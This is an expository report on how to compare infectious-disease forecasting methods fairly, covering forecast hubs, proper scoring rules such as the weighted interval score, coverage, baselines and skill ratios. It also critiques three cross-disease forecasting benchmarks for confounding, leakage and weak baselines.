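# How to compare infectious-disease forecasting methods fairly across places, diseases and time

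## What a disease forecast is and how its accuracy is measured

Infectious-disease forecasting means predicting, some weeks ahead, how many people will catch a disease, enter hospital with it or die of it. Health agencies use these forecasts to plan and to inform the public. A forecast differs from a projection, which estimates what would happen under some assumption, such as a new vaccination campaign. A forecast is not conditional on such an assumption, so anyone can compare it with the count that surveillance later reports (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*). Dozens of teams now forecast the same counts in the same weeks by very different methods, and an agency that receives their forecasts needs to know which to trust.

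### The parts of a forecast

The numbers below are a real forecast of new hospital admissions with confirmed influenza in Massachusetts for the week ending 19 November 2022. The forecast is from Flusight-baseline, a deliberately simple reference model, and appears in *Example forecast hub data* from hubverse, a project that writes shared software for forecasting collaborations.

| Probability level | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
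|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 22 | 31 | 45 | 51 | 57 | 71 | 80 |

Each entry is a quantile, so the model put a 5% probability on 22 admissions or fewer and a 25% probability on 45 or fewer. The middle entry, 51, is the median. Pairs of entries form prediction intervals. The central 50% interval is 45 to 57, the 80% interval is 31 to 71, and the 90% interval is 22 to 80. The original submission had 23 quantile levels, from 0.01 to 0.99.

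A forecast that gives only the 51 is a point forecast. The whole row is a probabilistic forecast, which is far more useful to a hospital because it shows that 80 admissions would be unusual but not very surprising.

The target is the quantity forecast, here weekly influenza admissions in Massachusetts. The horizon is how far ahead the forecast looks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs an influenza forecasting exercise through its *FluSight forecast hub*. In the 2025-26 season, teams submitted forecasts by Wednesday night, and horizon 0 meant the week ending that Saturday. That week's count was not yet available, so even horizon 0 was a prediction. Horizons 0 to 3 covered the four weeks after the latest data. Uncertainty grows quickly with the horizon. In the Massachusetts example, the 5% quantile drops from 22 admissions to 5 when the horizon increases by one week.

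A forecast task is one target at one place, forecast on one date for one horizon. FluSight asked for forecasts for 53 places (the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the nation) at four horizons on each of 32 Wednesdays. A team that submitted every forecast would have completed almost 6,800 tasks in the season for this one target. When people say that one method is more accurate than another, they nearly always mean that it has a better average score over a set of tasks like these.

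### Forecast hubs

Many influenza models already existed in the early 2010s, but their builders published months or years after the season, forecast different quantities and measured accuracy in different ways. The workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes this as the background to the contest CDC launched for the 2013-14 season. That contest became FluSight, which has run every season since except 2020-21. Challenges for dengue and West Nile virus followed.

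Forecast hubs grew out of these contests. A hub collects forecasts from many teams in one format before the outcomes are known. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Cramer and colleagues counted over 92 million individual predictions from 110 models in the hub as of May 2022. Any team could join, using any data and method, if its file had the right format. The hub stored no model code, but it stamped each file with the time of submission. This is its most important feature for fair comparison, because no team could improve a forecast after seeing the result.

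Hub organisers usually add two forecasts, a baseline and an ensemble of all submissions. They also act on the scores. In September 2021, the COVID-19 hub limited its main ensemble's case forecasts to one week ahead because the longer-range ones had proved unreliable. That December, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts.

Other groups have since copied the design for Europe and for Germany and Poland, and the United States now has separate hubs for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus). CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 36 groups with 46 eligible forecasts in the week of 11 November 2026. Their ensemble predicted 8,300 to 34,400 national admissions for the week ending 28 November. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, even though the forecast looked less than three weeks ahead.

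### The methods compared

Statistical time-series models forecast an outbreak by extending the series of past numbers, without modeling who infects whom. One entry in the COVID-19 hub, UMass-ar6_pooled, takes the fourth root of the weekly counts and predicts each week from the previous six. It uses the same coefficients for every state but a separate variance for each.

Mechanistic models simulate transmission. They divide a population into compartments, typically people who are susceptible, infected and recovered, and compute how people move between them. The hub's MOBS-GLEAM_COVID does this by age group for many local populations connected by travel. Modellers have usually fitted such models from scratch each season, which could produce simulated epidemics unlike any on record. In *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting*, Andronico,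 Paireau and Cauchemez (2024) built a mechanistic model that also learns from past seasons, so the mechanistic and statistical families already overlap.

Machine-learning methods fit flexible functions to past data, often with extra predictors. For example, One Health Trust's *Respiratory Illness Forecasts* come from neural networks that compress past admissions and related variables into an internal representation, which they then use to predict future admissions.

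Time-series foundation models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, are large models that developers pretrain on many series from unrelated fields, such as retail sales, electricity demand and web traffic. Users then apply them to a new series with little or no further training. This is attractive for epidemiology because a new disease offers only a few weeks of data to learn from. However, testers have to consider whether the pretraining data already included the outbreak used in the test.

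*Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness* cites evidence that pooled human judgement can match or beat most models on some outcomes. In December 2025, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus predicted 1,396 US measles cases in 2026, with a 50% interval from 696 to 2,644, according to Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025). They had raised their estimate from 959 after cases climbed in November.

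An ensemble combines several of these forecasts into one. The simplest method takes the median of all the models' forecasts at each quantile level. More complex methods give more weight to models that have performed well, as the FluSight Network did with 21 component models in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*. The CDC adopted that approach for the 2018-19 season.

A forecasting method's type is a poor guide to its rank. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) found that no type was consistently best across ten seasons of submissions. Statistical models mostly led when the target was influenza-like illness, but not in the more recent seasons, when the target was hospital admissions. CDC's own ensemble was near the top every year. They also found that teams with more years in the challenge forecast better, significantly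 so in four seasons, so a comparison between types is partly a comparison between experienced and inexperienced teams. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* lists statistical, mechanistic and ensemble models among both the best and the weakest performers.

### Why a score must be proper

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome. It is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same condition using an ideal forecaster, who knows the true distribution of outcomes. Under a proper rule, no other forecast scores better on average than the ideal forecaster's. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average.

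Scores that look sensible can easily fail this test, and FluSight used one of them for years. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Public-health users found it severe because it gave no credit for near misses. FluSight therefore used a "multibin" version up to the 2018-19 season, which added the probabilities of the correct category and its near neighbours before taking the logarithm.

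Suppose a forecaster believes that influenza activity has a 30% chance of being low, 40% of being medium and 30% of being high, and that the multibin rule also counts the probability placed one category either side of the outcome. If the forecaster reports these beliefs honestly, they score log 0.7 when the outcome is low or high and log 1 = 0 when it is medium, for an expected score of about −0.21. If they instead claim to be 100% certain of medium, they always get the perfect score of 0, because medium is within one category of every outcome. The rule therefore rewards the forecaster for claiming a certainty they do not have. Under the ordinary log score, the same false claim would score minus infinity if the outcome were low or high, which the forecaster believes has a 60% chance of happening.

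Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed that FluSight's rule had this defect. He doubted that anybody had gamed it on purpose. More likely, teams can drift from honest probabilities unintentionally, because they routinely tune their models to do well on the official score. The argument for the multibin rule was that practitioners could understand it as a measure of whether a forecast was close enough to be useful. Bracher proposed ranking forecasts by a proper score and reporting the more intuitive measure beside it. This seems right, since the score used for ranking need not be the one used to explain accuracy to practitioners.

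A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts from teams that want a good average score, but not necessarily from teams that want to come first, which matters for any league table. Most contests give the prize to the highest total score, a mechanism that *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) calls Simple Max. Under Simple Max, a competitor can improve their chance of winning by reporting something far from their true belief. An honest forecast close to everyone else's will rarely win outright, so a team that cares only about winning has a reason to exaggerate.

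### The weighted interval score

Hubs collect quantiles, so they need a proper score that works on quantiles. The building block is the interval score. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, it is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u.

The first term is the width of the interval. The others are penalties that apply only when the outcome falls outside the interval, and they grow with its distance from the interval. The penalty per unit of distance is 4 points for a 50% interval (α = 0.5), 10 for an 80% interval and 100 for a 98% interval.

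The factor 2/α makes the score proper. If a forecaster raises the upper end u by one unit, the width always grows by 1, but the penalty falls by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above u. Raising u therefore improves the expected score as long as the probability of an outcome above u is greater than α/2. The best u is the point with probability α/2 above it, which is the upper quantile the forecaster was supposed to report. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

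A forecast with a median m and K intervals gets the weighted interval score (WIS), in which lower is better:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2)·IS_k] / (K + ½).

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) sets out this version for the COVID-19 hub, where K is 11. The weights α_k/2 cancel the 2/α_k in the penalties, so a miss adds one point per unit of distance for every interval, and only the widths are still weighted.

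For example, a forecast has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 90 to 112 and an 80% interval from 80 to 130. The outcome is 140.

- The median misses by 40, and half of that is 20.
- The 50% interval has an interval score of 22 + 4 × 28 = 134. Its weight is 0.25, which gives 33.5.
- The 80% interval has an interval score of 50 + 10 × 10 = 150. Its weight is 0.1, which gives 15.

The sum is 68.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 27.4.

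The same arithmetic splits the score into what the forecast paid for being wide and what it paid for being too low:

| | Width | Under-prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 20 |
| 50% interval | 5.5 | 28 |
| 80% interval | 5 | 10 |
| Sum | 10.5 | 58 |
| Divided by 2.5 | 4.2 | 23.2 |

So 4.2 points come from width and 23.2 from under-prediction. If the outcome had been below the median, the penalty would have counted as over-prediction. This split helps identify why a team scored badly. A team could try narrower prediction intervals if most of its score comes from width. If most comes from under-prediction, it has repeatedly missed rises.

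A second, more cautious forecast keeps the median at 100 but widens the 50% interval to 80–125 and the 80% interval to 60–160. If the outcome is a surprising 140, its WIS is 22.5, better than the original's 27.4. If the outcome is an uneventful 105, the cautious forecast gets 9.5 and the original gets a better 5.2. If those were the only two possible outcomes, the cautious forecast would have the better average score whenever the probability of the surprise was above about 47%. Which method looks better therefore depends on how many surprises the test period contained.

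### Absolute error, the CRPS and the log score

With no intervals (K = 0), the formula reduces to |y − m|, the absolute error of the median. The WIS therefore extends absolute error to account for uncertainty, and it keeps the same units, such as admissions or deaths. In the example, the absolute error is 40 but the WIS is only 27.4, because the forecast gave some probability to higher values. If the outcome is 105 instead, the absolute error is 5 and the WIS is slightly higher, at 5.2, because the WIS penalizes the width of the intervals even when the forecast is good.

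As the number of evenly spaced intervals grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an older score for complete distributions:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is x or less. The second term is 0 when x is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise, which is the curve for a forecast that was certain of the correct outcome. The integral adds up the squared gap between the two curves. Bracher and colleagues rescored 26 models from the 2016-17 FluSight season and found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and the WIS with 23 quantiles.

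Agreement with the log score was only moderate because the scores define a good forecast differently. The log score depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred, while the WIS and the CRPS take into account how far the forecast was from that value. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, F with a mean of 60 and G with a mean of 80 and less spread. The number needed turns out to be 190, which was nearly impossible under both forecasts. F scores better on the log score (−9.37 to −9.69, where higher is better) because its fatter tail left slightly more probability at 190. G scores better on the WIS (87.8 to 103.9, where lower is better) because its predictions were closer to 190. A hospital that had prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F, so G was the better forecast for that hospital, though still a bad one.

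If a single confident error would be very harmful, the log score is the better guide because it penalizes such errors more severely, as Bracher and colleagues concede. Two of the 26 FluSight models had quite accurate medians but much too thin tails, so they did well on the WIS and terribly on the log score. All the scores agreed on the three best models of that season.

The hubs decided against the log score for practical reasons. Computing it from quantiles requires guessing the shape of the distribution between and beyond them. The guess beyond the outermost quantiles is unavoidable because even a perfectly calibrated 98% interval misses one outcome in fifty, or about one a week across more than fifty states and territories. The log score also becomes minus infinity when a forecast gave the outcome no probability. CDC cut the score off at −10 to keep one such miss from dominating an average,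 but the cut-off makes the score improper.

Older influenza papers use "skill" to mean the exponentiated log score, a number between 0 and 1 that *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) explains. Hines and colleagues still had to use that measure for the seasons up to 2019-20 and a form of the WIS for later ones. In the rest of this report, "skill" means accuracy relative to a baseline, as it does in weather forecasting.

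### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a method's prediction intervals at a given level. About 90% of outcomes should fall inside well-calibrated 90% intervals. Lower coverage means the method is overconfident, and higher coverage means its intervals are wider than they need to be. Coverage is simple to explain and quickly reveals when a method's uncertainty estimates are very unreliable.

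Coverage cannot rank methods, because a method can have perfect coverage and still be useless. A forecaster could achieve exactly 50% coverage with its 50% intervals by giving an interval from zero to the entire population on half of all tasks and an interval around some impossible number on the other half. A milder version of this happens in practice. The figures below are for US COVID-19 admissions from November 2024 to July 2025 and come from NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, part of a training course on outbreak forecasting.

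| Model | Mean WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 41.2 | 56% | 91% |
| Hub baseline | 59.7 | 63% | 85% |
| CMU-climate_baseline | 130.4 | 49% | 93% |

The third model forecasts each week from what happened at the same time of year since 2022. Its coverage is the best of the three at the 50% level and better than the hub baseline's at 90%, but its WIS is more than twice the baseline's. Half of that score comes from the width of its prediction intervals, and nearly all the rest comes from over-prediction.

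Bracher and colleagues compare two models that were more closely matched, using forecasts from the 2016-17 influenza season. The 80% intervals of SARIMA, a standard time-series model, covered 88% of outcomes, which was closer to the 80% target than the 100% covered by those of a rival model, KCDE. But KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 against 0.35 percentage points, because its intervals were similar in width but better positioned. Statisticians call the goal "sharpness subject to calibration", meaning that among forecasts with reliable probabilities, the narrowest is best. A proper score takes both sharpness and calibration into account, and coverage should be reported alongside it as a check.

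### Baseline and skill

A weighted interval score (WIS) of 41 can't be interpreted by itself, because the same score would be very good in a winter of sudden waves and very poor in a quiet summer. Evaluators therefore divide it by the score of a baseline, a simple reference forecast that any serious method ought to beat. The COVID-19 hub's baseline uses the latest observed value as its median for every coming week and sets the spread from the size of past weekly changes. Other baselines are possible, and a method that scores better than one baseline can score worse than another.

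Skill is accuracy relative to the baseline on the same forecast tasks, and the skill ratio expresses it as a number:

skill ratio = method's mean score / baseline's mean score.

A method beats the baseline if its skill ratio is below 1. The hub ensemble in the table has a skill ratio of 41.2/59.7 = 0.69, so its average score was 31% lower than the baseline's. The climate model, which missed one week, has a skill ratio of about 2.2.

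People most often break the definition's requirement that methods be compared on the same tasks. The NFIDD table also has a model with a mean WIS of 7.6 and another with 1,315. The first came from a CDC team that submitted forecasts on only eleven dates, at the two shortest horizons and for 47 places. The second was Metaculus, whose forecasters predicted only the national total, where the counts and hence the errors are very large. To judge the quality of either model, we have to compare it with the baseline on the tasks it attempted. The usual solution is relative WIS, which makes such comparisons for all pairs of methods at once.

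A ratio's reliability also depends on how much evidence it is based on. hubverse publishes a toy evaluation of three influenza models on 16 forecast tasks, covering two states on two dates at four horizons. The mean absolute errors are 401.9 for the baseline, 277.0 for PSI-DICE and 416.4 for MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH, so the latter two models' ratios to the baseline are 0.69 and 1.04. The COVID-19 ensemble also had a ratio of 0.69, but that figure is much more trustworthy because it comes from nearly 7,000 forecasts. Even those forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would, because neighbouring states go through the same wave in the same weeks. Bracher and colleagues note that the standard significance test for comparing two forecasters has no generally accepted extension to forecasts that depend on each other across places.

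Suppose three methods have forecast the same three outbreaks, and each of the following skill ratios is based on plenty of data.

| | Influenza admissions, large state | Dengue cases, one city | COVID-19 deaths, small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Method B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Method C | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Which method is best depends on how the scores are combined and what the forecast is for. Each method leads in one of the three places. Averaging the ratios puts C first, with 0.85 against 0.88 for B and 0.92 for A. Adding up the raw scores puts A first if the baseline's mean WIS was 200 in the state, 40 in the city and 5 in the country, because the state then makes up most of the total. The city's health department needs only the city's results, so it would choose B. A hospital that needs to know only whether admissions will exceed its beds might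 find none of these scores useful.

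## The case for one ranking over many diseases and places

Averaging the skill ratios of methods A, B and C put C first, although A was better in the large state and B in the city. Supporters of a single ranking would defend that result because only C beat the baseline in all three places, while A and B may each have led by chance in a season that suited them. Forecasters in a fourth place with no forecasting record of its own would have good reason to start with C.

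### Luck, selective choice and new outbreaks

A broad test reduces luck in a way that a long test in one place cannot. Suppose that the accuracy gap between two methods varies from setting to setting with variance τ². Each setting supplies n forecast tasks, which measure its own gap with an error variance of σ²/n. The average gap over m independent settings then has variance

(τ² + σ²/n) / m.

More tasks from the same place shrink only σ²/n. Twenty seasons of influenza in Ohio can show precisely which method suits influenza in Ohio, but they do not reduce τ². Suppose one method is 5% more accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between settings. Even with plenty of data in each setting, a test on four settings will put the worse method ahead about 31% of the time. With forty settings, this falls to about 6%.

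Researchers also choose their own test data, and the fewer datasets they use, the easier it is to make a particular method look good. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 methods on standard datasets about tourism, retail sales, road traffic and other subjects, then looked for the selection of datasets that would rank each method highest. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of published studies, six of the 13 methods could come first and ten could reach the top three. With three datasets, twelve could reach the top three. One convolutional network, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on single datasets, yet a researcher could present it as the best method on as many as six. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of identifying the wrong method as best by about 40%.

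These are worst cases, because a collection of this size contains over 700 possible sets of four datasets and a method needed only one favourable set to count. Roque and colleagues did not measure how often researchers pick such a set, and they used no disease data. But epidemic forecasters have just as much freedom to choose their datasets. *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) lists four papers that introduced models for epidemics spreading between regions, and the papers used one, two, three and five datasets. A large shared benchmark takes this freedom away from anyone proposing a new method, provided its builders chose the datasets before seeing the scores.

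The strongest argument for a single ranking is that agencies sometimes have to choose a method before any local evidence exists. In the first weeks of the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, or of COVID-19 in 2020, there were no past forecasts of the outbreak to compare. If a new outbreak is like a random draw from past ones, the method with the best average score on past outbreaks also has the best expected score on the new one. An agency does not have to weight every disease equally. It could average over respiratory viruses alone, but chance would then affect the ranking more because there would be fewer settings.

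Three comparisons have tried to supply such an average. Each produced an overall winner, and each time it was a different kind of method.

### Boosted trees with 46 predictors

In *A Comparison of Infectious Disease Forecasting Methods across Locations, Diseases, and Time*, Dixon, Keshavamurthy and colleagues (2022) forecast monthly cases of campylobacteriosis (a common gut infection), typhoid and Q fever (which people mostly catch from livestock). They trained their models on regional data from seven countries for 2009 to 2017 and tested them on data for January to August 2018 from Australia, Israel and the United States, the only three countries with consistent data for that year.

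The statistical candidate was GLARMA, a time-series model for counts. Random forests and boosted trees were also candidates. Both combine many decision trees, but boosting adds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The two neural networks were an encoder-decoder and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The encoder-decoder compresses the past year into a set of numbers and turns them into a forecast, while the MLP is the simplest kind of network. None of the candidates was a naive forecast.

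Boosted trees had the lowest point error overall for all three diseases, on all three error measures. The MLP came last almost everywhere. The winners changed when Dixon and colleagues split the results. In the table, "or" means the winner depended on the error measure.

| | Campylobacteriosis | Q fever | Typhoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Boosted trees | Boosted trees | Boosted trees |
| Australia | Boosted trees | Boosted trees | Boosted trees or GLARMA |
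| Israel | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, GLARMA or encoder-decoder | All tied |
| United States | Boosted trees and GLARMA tied | All tied | Random forest |
| 1 month ahead | Boosted trees | Random forest | Encoder-decoder |
| 2–5 months ahead | Boosted trees | All tree methods close | Boosted trees or GLARMA |
| 6–8 months ahead | Random forest or boosted trees | Boosted trees | MLP |

The worst method overall was the best for typhoid at six to eight months. This could easily be luck, because the result covers three months of a disease that averaged about one case per region per month in Australia and far fewer elsewhere. Dixon and colleagues reply that such differences are too small to matter in practice, which is fair for typhoid, and they recommend boosted trees to anyone who wants a single method.

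Every forecast started from the end of 2017, so "one month ahead" always means January and "six to eight months ahead" always means June to August. The test therefore cannot separate the effects of horizon and season. Campylobacteriosis was easier to forecast two to five months ahead than one month ahead, which is hard to explain by the horizon alone.

The overall win for campylobacteriosis also has a narrower basis than it appears to. Dixon and colleagues averaged errors in case counts over months, then regions, then countries. Australian regions averaged 190 cases a month, against about 40 in the other two countries, so the eight Australian regions probably determined most of the result.

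A more basic problem is that the trees may have had much more information than GLARMA. They used 46 predictors, including climate, population, sanitation and child mortality. Dixon and colleagues call GLARMA univariate in one passage, which would mean that it used only past case counts, but elsewhere they write that all the models had the same inputs. If GLARMA had only case counts, its loss to the trees confounds the difference in method with the difference in information.

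Suppose GLARMA has an error of 10 using past cases, and boosted trees have an error of 7 using all 46 predictors. If the trees' error stayed at 7 with past cases alone, the improvement would come from the method, and if it rose to 10, from the extra predictors. Dixon and colleagues don't report this test. They did try the trees without the name of the region, which made the forecasts slightly better on average.

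The trees also learned from all seven countries at once, while GLARMA seems to have been fitted separately to each region. The trees may have used later data as well. For each month, they averaged 12 predictions based on data from one to twelve months earlier. For January 2018, those data end in December 2017, but for August 2018 they would run to July 2018, which is inside the test period. The paper does not make clear whether the authors prevented this.

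Dixon and colleagues can answer that coping with 46 predictors is itself a strength of trees. ARIMAX, a related statistical model, struggled to converge with so many, and selecting predictors by hand soon becomes unmanageable. An agency choosing a complete system could reasonably count this in the trees' favor, but it could not infer that trees would forecast better somewhere without those data. Apart from past cases, most of the influential predictors were things like population density and sanitation, which change slowly, so they can indicate what kind of place is being forecast but not when cases will rise.

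The trees' advantage over the neural networks is more convincing because both had the same predictors, although the authors tried fewer settings for the networks.

### Ten thousand outbreaks

In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test aimed at new outbreaks. They took weekly records of 13 diseases from 248 places, smoothed each series and cut it at the low points between waves. They kept every piece that lasted 8 to 52 weeks, which gave 10,799 outbreaks. Eleven models then forecast one to four weeks ahead as each outbreak progressed, starting once eight weeks of data were available.

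All the models gave 23 quantiles, so the test could score whole distributions. The main score was the weighted interval score (WIS) divided by the outcome, which lets weeks with very few cases dominate the average.

| Model | Type | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | Statistical | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| ETS | Statistical | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| MLP | MLP family | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
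| N-BEATS | MLP family | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| N-HiTS | MLP family | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| TFT | Transformer | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Informer | Transformer | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| RNN | Recurrent | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 4.8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

The ranking depends on both the forecast horizon and the score. N-BEATS and TFT tie for first at one week, N-HiTS is narrowly ahead at three weeks, and the plain MLP leads at four. ARIMA's score more than doubles between one week and four. By squared error, however, the best of the eleven models at one week is ETS, which extrapolates from weighted averages of past values.

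ETS was also the best model before an outbreak's peak, and TFT was the best after it. Adiga and colleagues take this as a reason to train and select models by phase. This is hard to do in real time, because an agency can be sure that a peak has passed only some weeks later. The MLP family did consistently well in both phases. A method like that is a sensible choice when the phase is unknown, so this result partly supports a single ranking.

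The scores are in some doubt because the formula printed by Adiga and colleagues multiplies the interval widths by α/2 but leaves the penalties at 2/α per unit, whereas the proper WIS multiplies both terms by α/2. Under the printed formula, a forecaster would do best to place the upper end of a 50% interval where the probability of exceeding it is α²/4, or about 6%, when it should be 25%. The printed formula may only be missing a pair of brackets. But the WIS of a reasonable forecast is normally smaller than its absolute error, and TFT's WIS at one week averaged 270% of the outcome, while its median forecasts missed by an average of 50%. Scoring with the printed formula could explain this gap, as could a different treatment of weeks with almost no cases. The percentage errors of the medians don't depend on the WIS formula, and they give similar rankings, with TFT first at one week, the MLP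 first at four weeks and ARIMA last at four. However, they put ETS much closer to the leaders at one week, with an error of 56%, ahead of the plain MLP at 65%.

This comparison also confounds the method with the data used to train it. Adiga and colleagues fitted ARIMA and ETS afresh to each outbreak, sometimes on only eight data points, but trained the neural networks on about 6,500 other outbreaks. Eight weeks of rising cases contain no example of an epidemic starting to decline, whereas the networks' training data contained thousands. This probably explains much of the difference at four weeks. Statistical models can also learn from many places, as UMass-ar6_pooled does in the COVID-19 hub, so the comparison should have included a similar model trained on the same 6,500 outbreaks.

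Adiga and colleagues could reply that agencies would use the methods this way. When a new disease appears, a network trained on a century of epidemics could be ready to run, while a model fitted to the new outbreak alone would have only a few weeks of data. This is a good reply, but it means the finding is about the value of training on past outbreaks. Such training is also not enough by itself, since TCN learned from the same outbreaks as the MLP and still did worse than ETS when the four horizons were combined.

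The data split gives the networks a further advantage. Outbreaks were assigned at random, 60% to the training set and 20% to the test set, and the paper describes the test outbreaks as completely unseen. But each "outbreak" is one wave in one place, so a COVID-19 wave that hit all 50 US states can appear as 50 outbreaks, with about 30 in the training set and 10 in the test set. A network that forecasts the wave in Ohio may already have been trained on the same wave's rise and fall in Michigan, while ARIMA and ETS have only Ohio's data up to the forecast date.

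Consecutive outbreaks in one place also overlap. Adiga and colleagues added four weeks of data to both ends of each outbreak, so roughly the last eight weeks of one are the first eight weeks of the next. This is leakage, though its effect on the ranking is unknown. They could measure that effect by training only on outbreaks before a certain date. They could also hold out whole diseases, which would test more directly how well the networks forecast a new one.

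The average depends heavily on old epidemics. Polio, measles, scarlet fever, smallpox and diphtheria account for 71% of the outbreaks, from US records that end between 1949 and 1997. COVID-19, influenza and RSV account for about a quarter. The test deliberately includes a variety of diseases because nobody knows what the next outbreak will look like, but an agency facing a new respiratory virus might prefer the average for those three alone. The test also contains only periods that turned out to be waves, so it cannot show how often a model predicts an outbreak that never comes.

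None of IDOBE's eleven models simply repeats the latest value, and results from Lyu and colleagues suggest that this omission matters. They tested 11 methods that use data from neighbouring regions on 11 datasets, ten of them about COVID-19, and retrained every method from scratch after every eight time steps, as a forecaster might in practice. Most of the methods did worse than repeating the last value at horizons from one day to one month, even during outbreaks, when a last-value forecast ought to fail. These methods learned from only the latest 100 time points, so the result does not directly apply to networks trained on 6,500 outbreaks. But readers of IDOBE cannot assume that its leading models beat a last-value forecast, and adding one to the comparison would take almost no work.

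### Forty datasets and two foundation models

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 datasets, each with 4 to 107 related series, such as cases by province. The models included two time-series foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. The short-, medium- and long-term tests covered 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data; 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data; and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data.

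The main measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = mean absolute error of the forecast / mean absolute change between consecutive training observations.

A value below 1 means the forecast's error was smaller than the series' usual change in one step. Panja and colleagues ranked the models on each dataset and averaged each model's ranks. In the short-term test, Chronos-2 had an average rank of 2.0 and TimesFM 2.4. The next best were KAN (a recent type of neural network) at 5.7, random forests at 6.0 and XGBoost (a boosted-tree program) at 6.3.

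Panja and colleagues conclude that foundation models excel on airborne and droplet-borne diseases, while simpler machine-learning models better capture diseases spread by mosquitoes or by contact. Their detailed results do not support this very well. The table counts the datasets on which one of the two foundation models had or tied for the lowest error. RMSE, the root mean squared error, gives large misses more weight.

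| Transmission | Short-term MASE | Medium-term MASE | Short-term RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne (COVID-19, measles, tuberculosis) | 20 of 24 | 15 of 22 | 16 of 24 |
| Mosquito-borne (dengue, chikungunya, Zika) | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Droplet-borne (influenza) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Contact (chickenpox) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

On MASE, the foundation models led about as often for mosquito-borne diseases as for airborne ones. Only RMSE shows a difference, which is modest. The contact group is a single dataset of chickenpox in Hungary, and both influenza datasets come from the United States over overlapping years. The airborne group is almost entirely COVID-19. These data are too limited to show that the way a disease spreads determines which model works.

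The paper describes its test in one passage as fixed-origin, with all forecasts starting from one date, and in another as rolling-window, with the starting date moving forward. The error formulas point clearly to a fixed origin, because each error covers observations N+1 to N+h, where N is the length of the training data and h is the horizon. Panja and colleagues average the errors over the series in a dataset but not over forecast dates, so each dataset contributes only one test period, at its end.

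For some diseases, that period is a poor test. Both influenza datasets end in September 2020, so even the 12-week test covers only the summer, outside the influenza season. The short-term test for COVID-19 in the Czech Republic is one week in May 2024. Chronos-2's forecasts of the regional counts for that week were off by an average of 0.7 cases, while those of the benchmark's Naive model were off by 217.

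This gap casts doubt on the baseline. Panja and colleagues describe the Naive model as repeating the last observation. If it did, its large error would mean that cases fell from hundreds to almost none overnight and that every good model predicted the fall, which is very unlikely. The same pattern appears in Belgium, with errors of 291 and 3.7, and in Switzerland, with errors of 1,605 and 3.9. The Naive model's forecasts look more like a long-run average. A true last-value forecast would probably have done very well in these quiet weeks, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the foundation models can beat one.

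Panja and colleagues first tested for significance with the Friedman test, which checks whether the models' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The p-values were below 0.01 for every horizon and error measure, which shows only that the models are not all equally good.

They then compared each model with the best one. The two foundation models were statistically indistinguishable. KAN, random forests and XGBoost were mostly significantly worse on MASE, but KAN was not significantly worse than the foundation models on absolute and squared error. On a percentage error, all three rivals were within range of the best model in several cases. The tests therefore support a leading group more strongly than a single winner.

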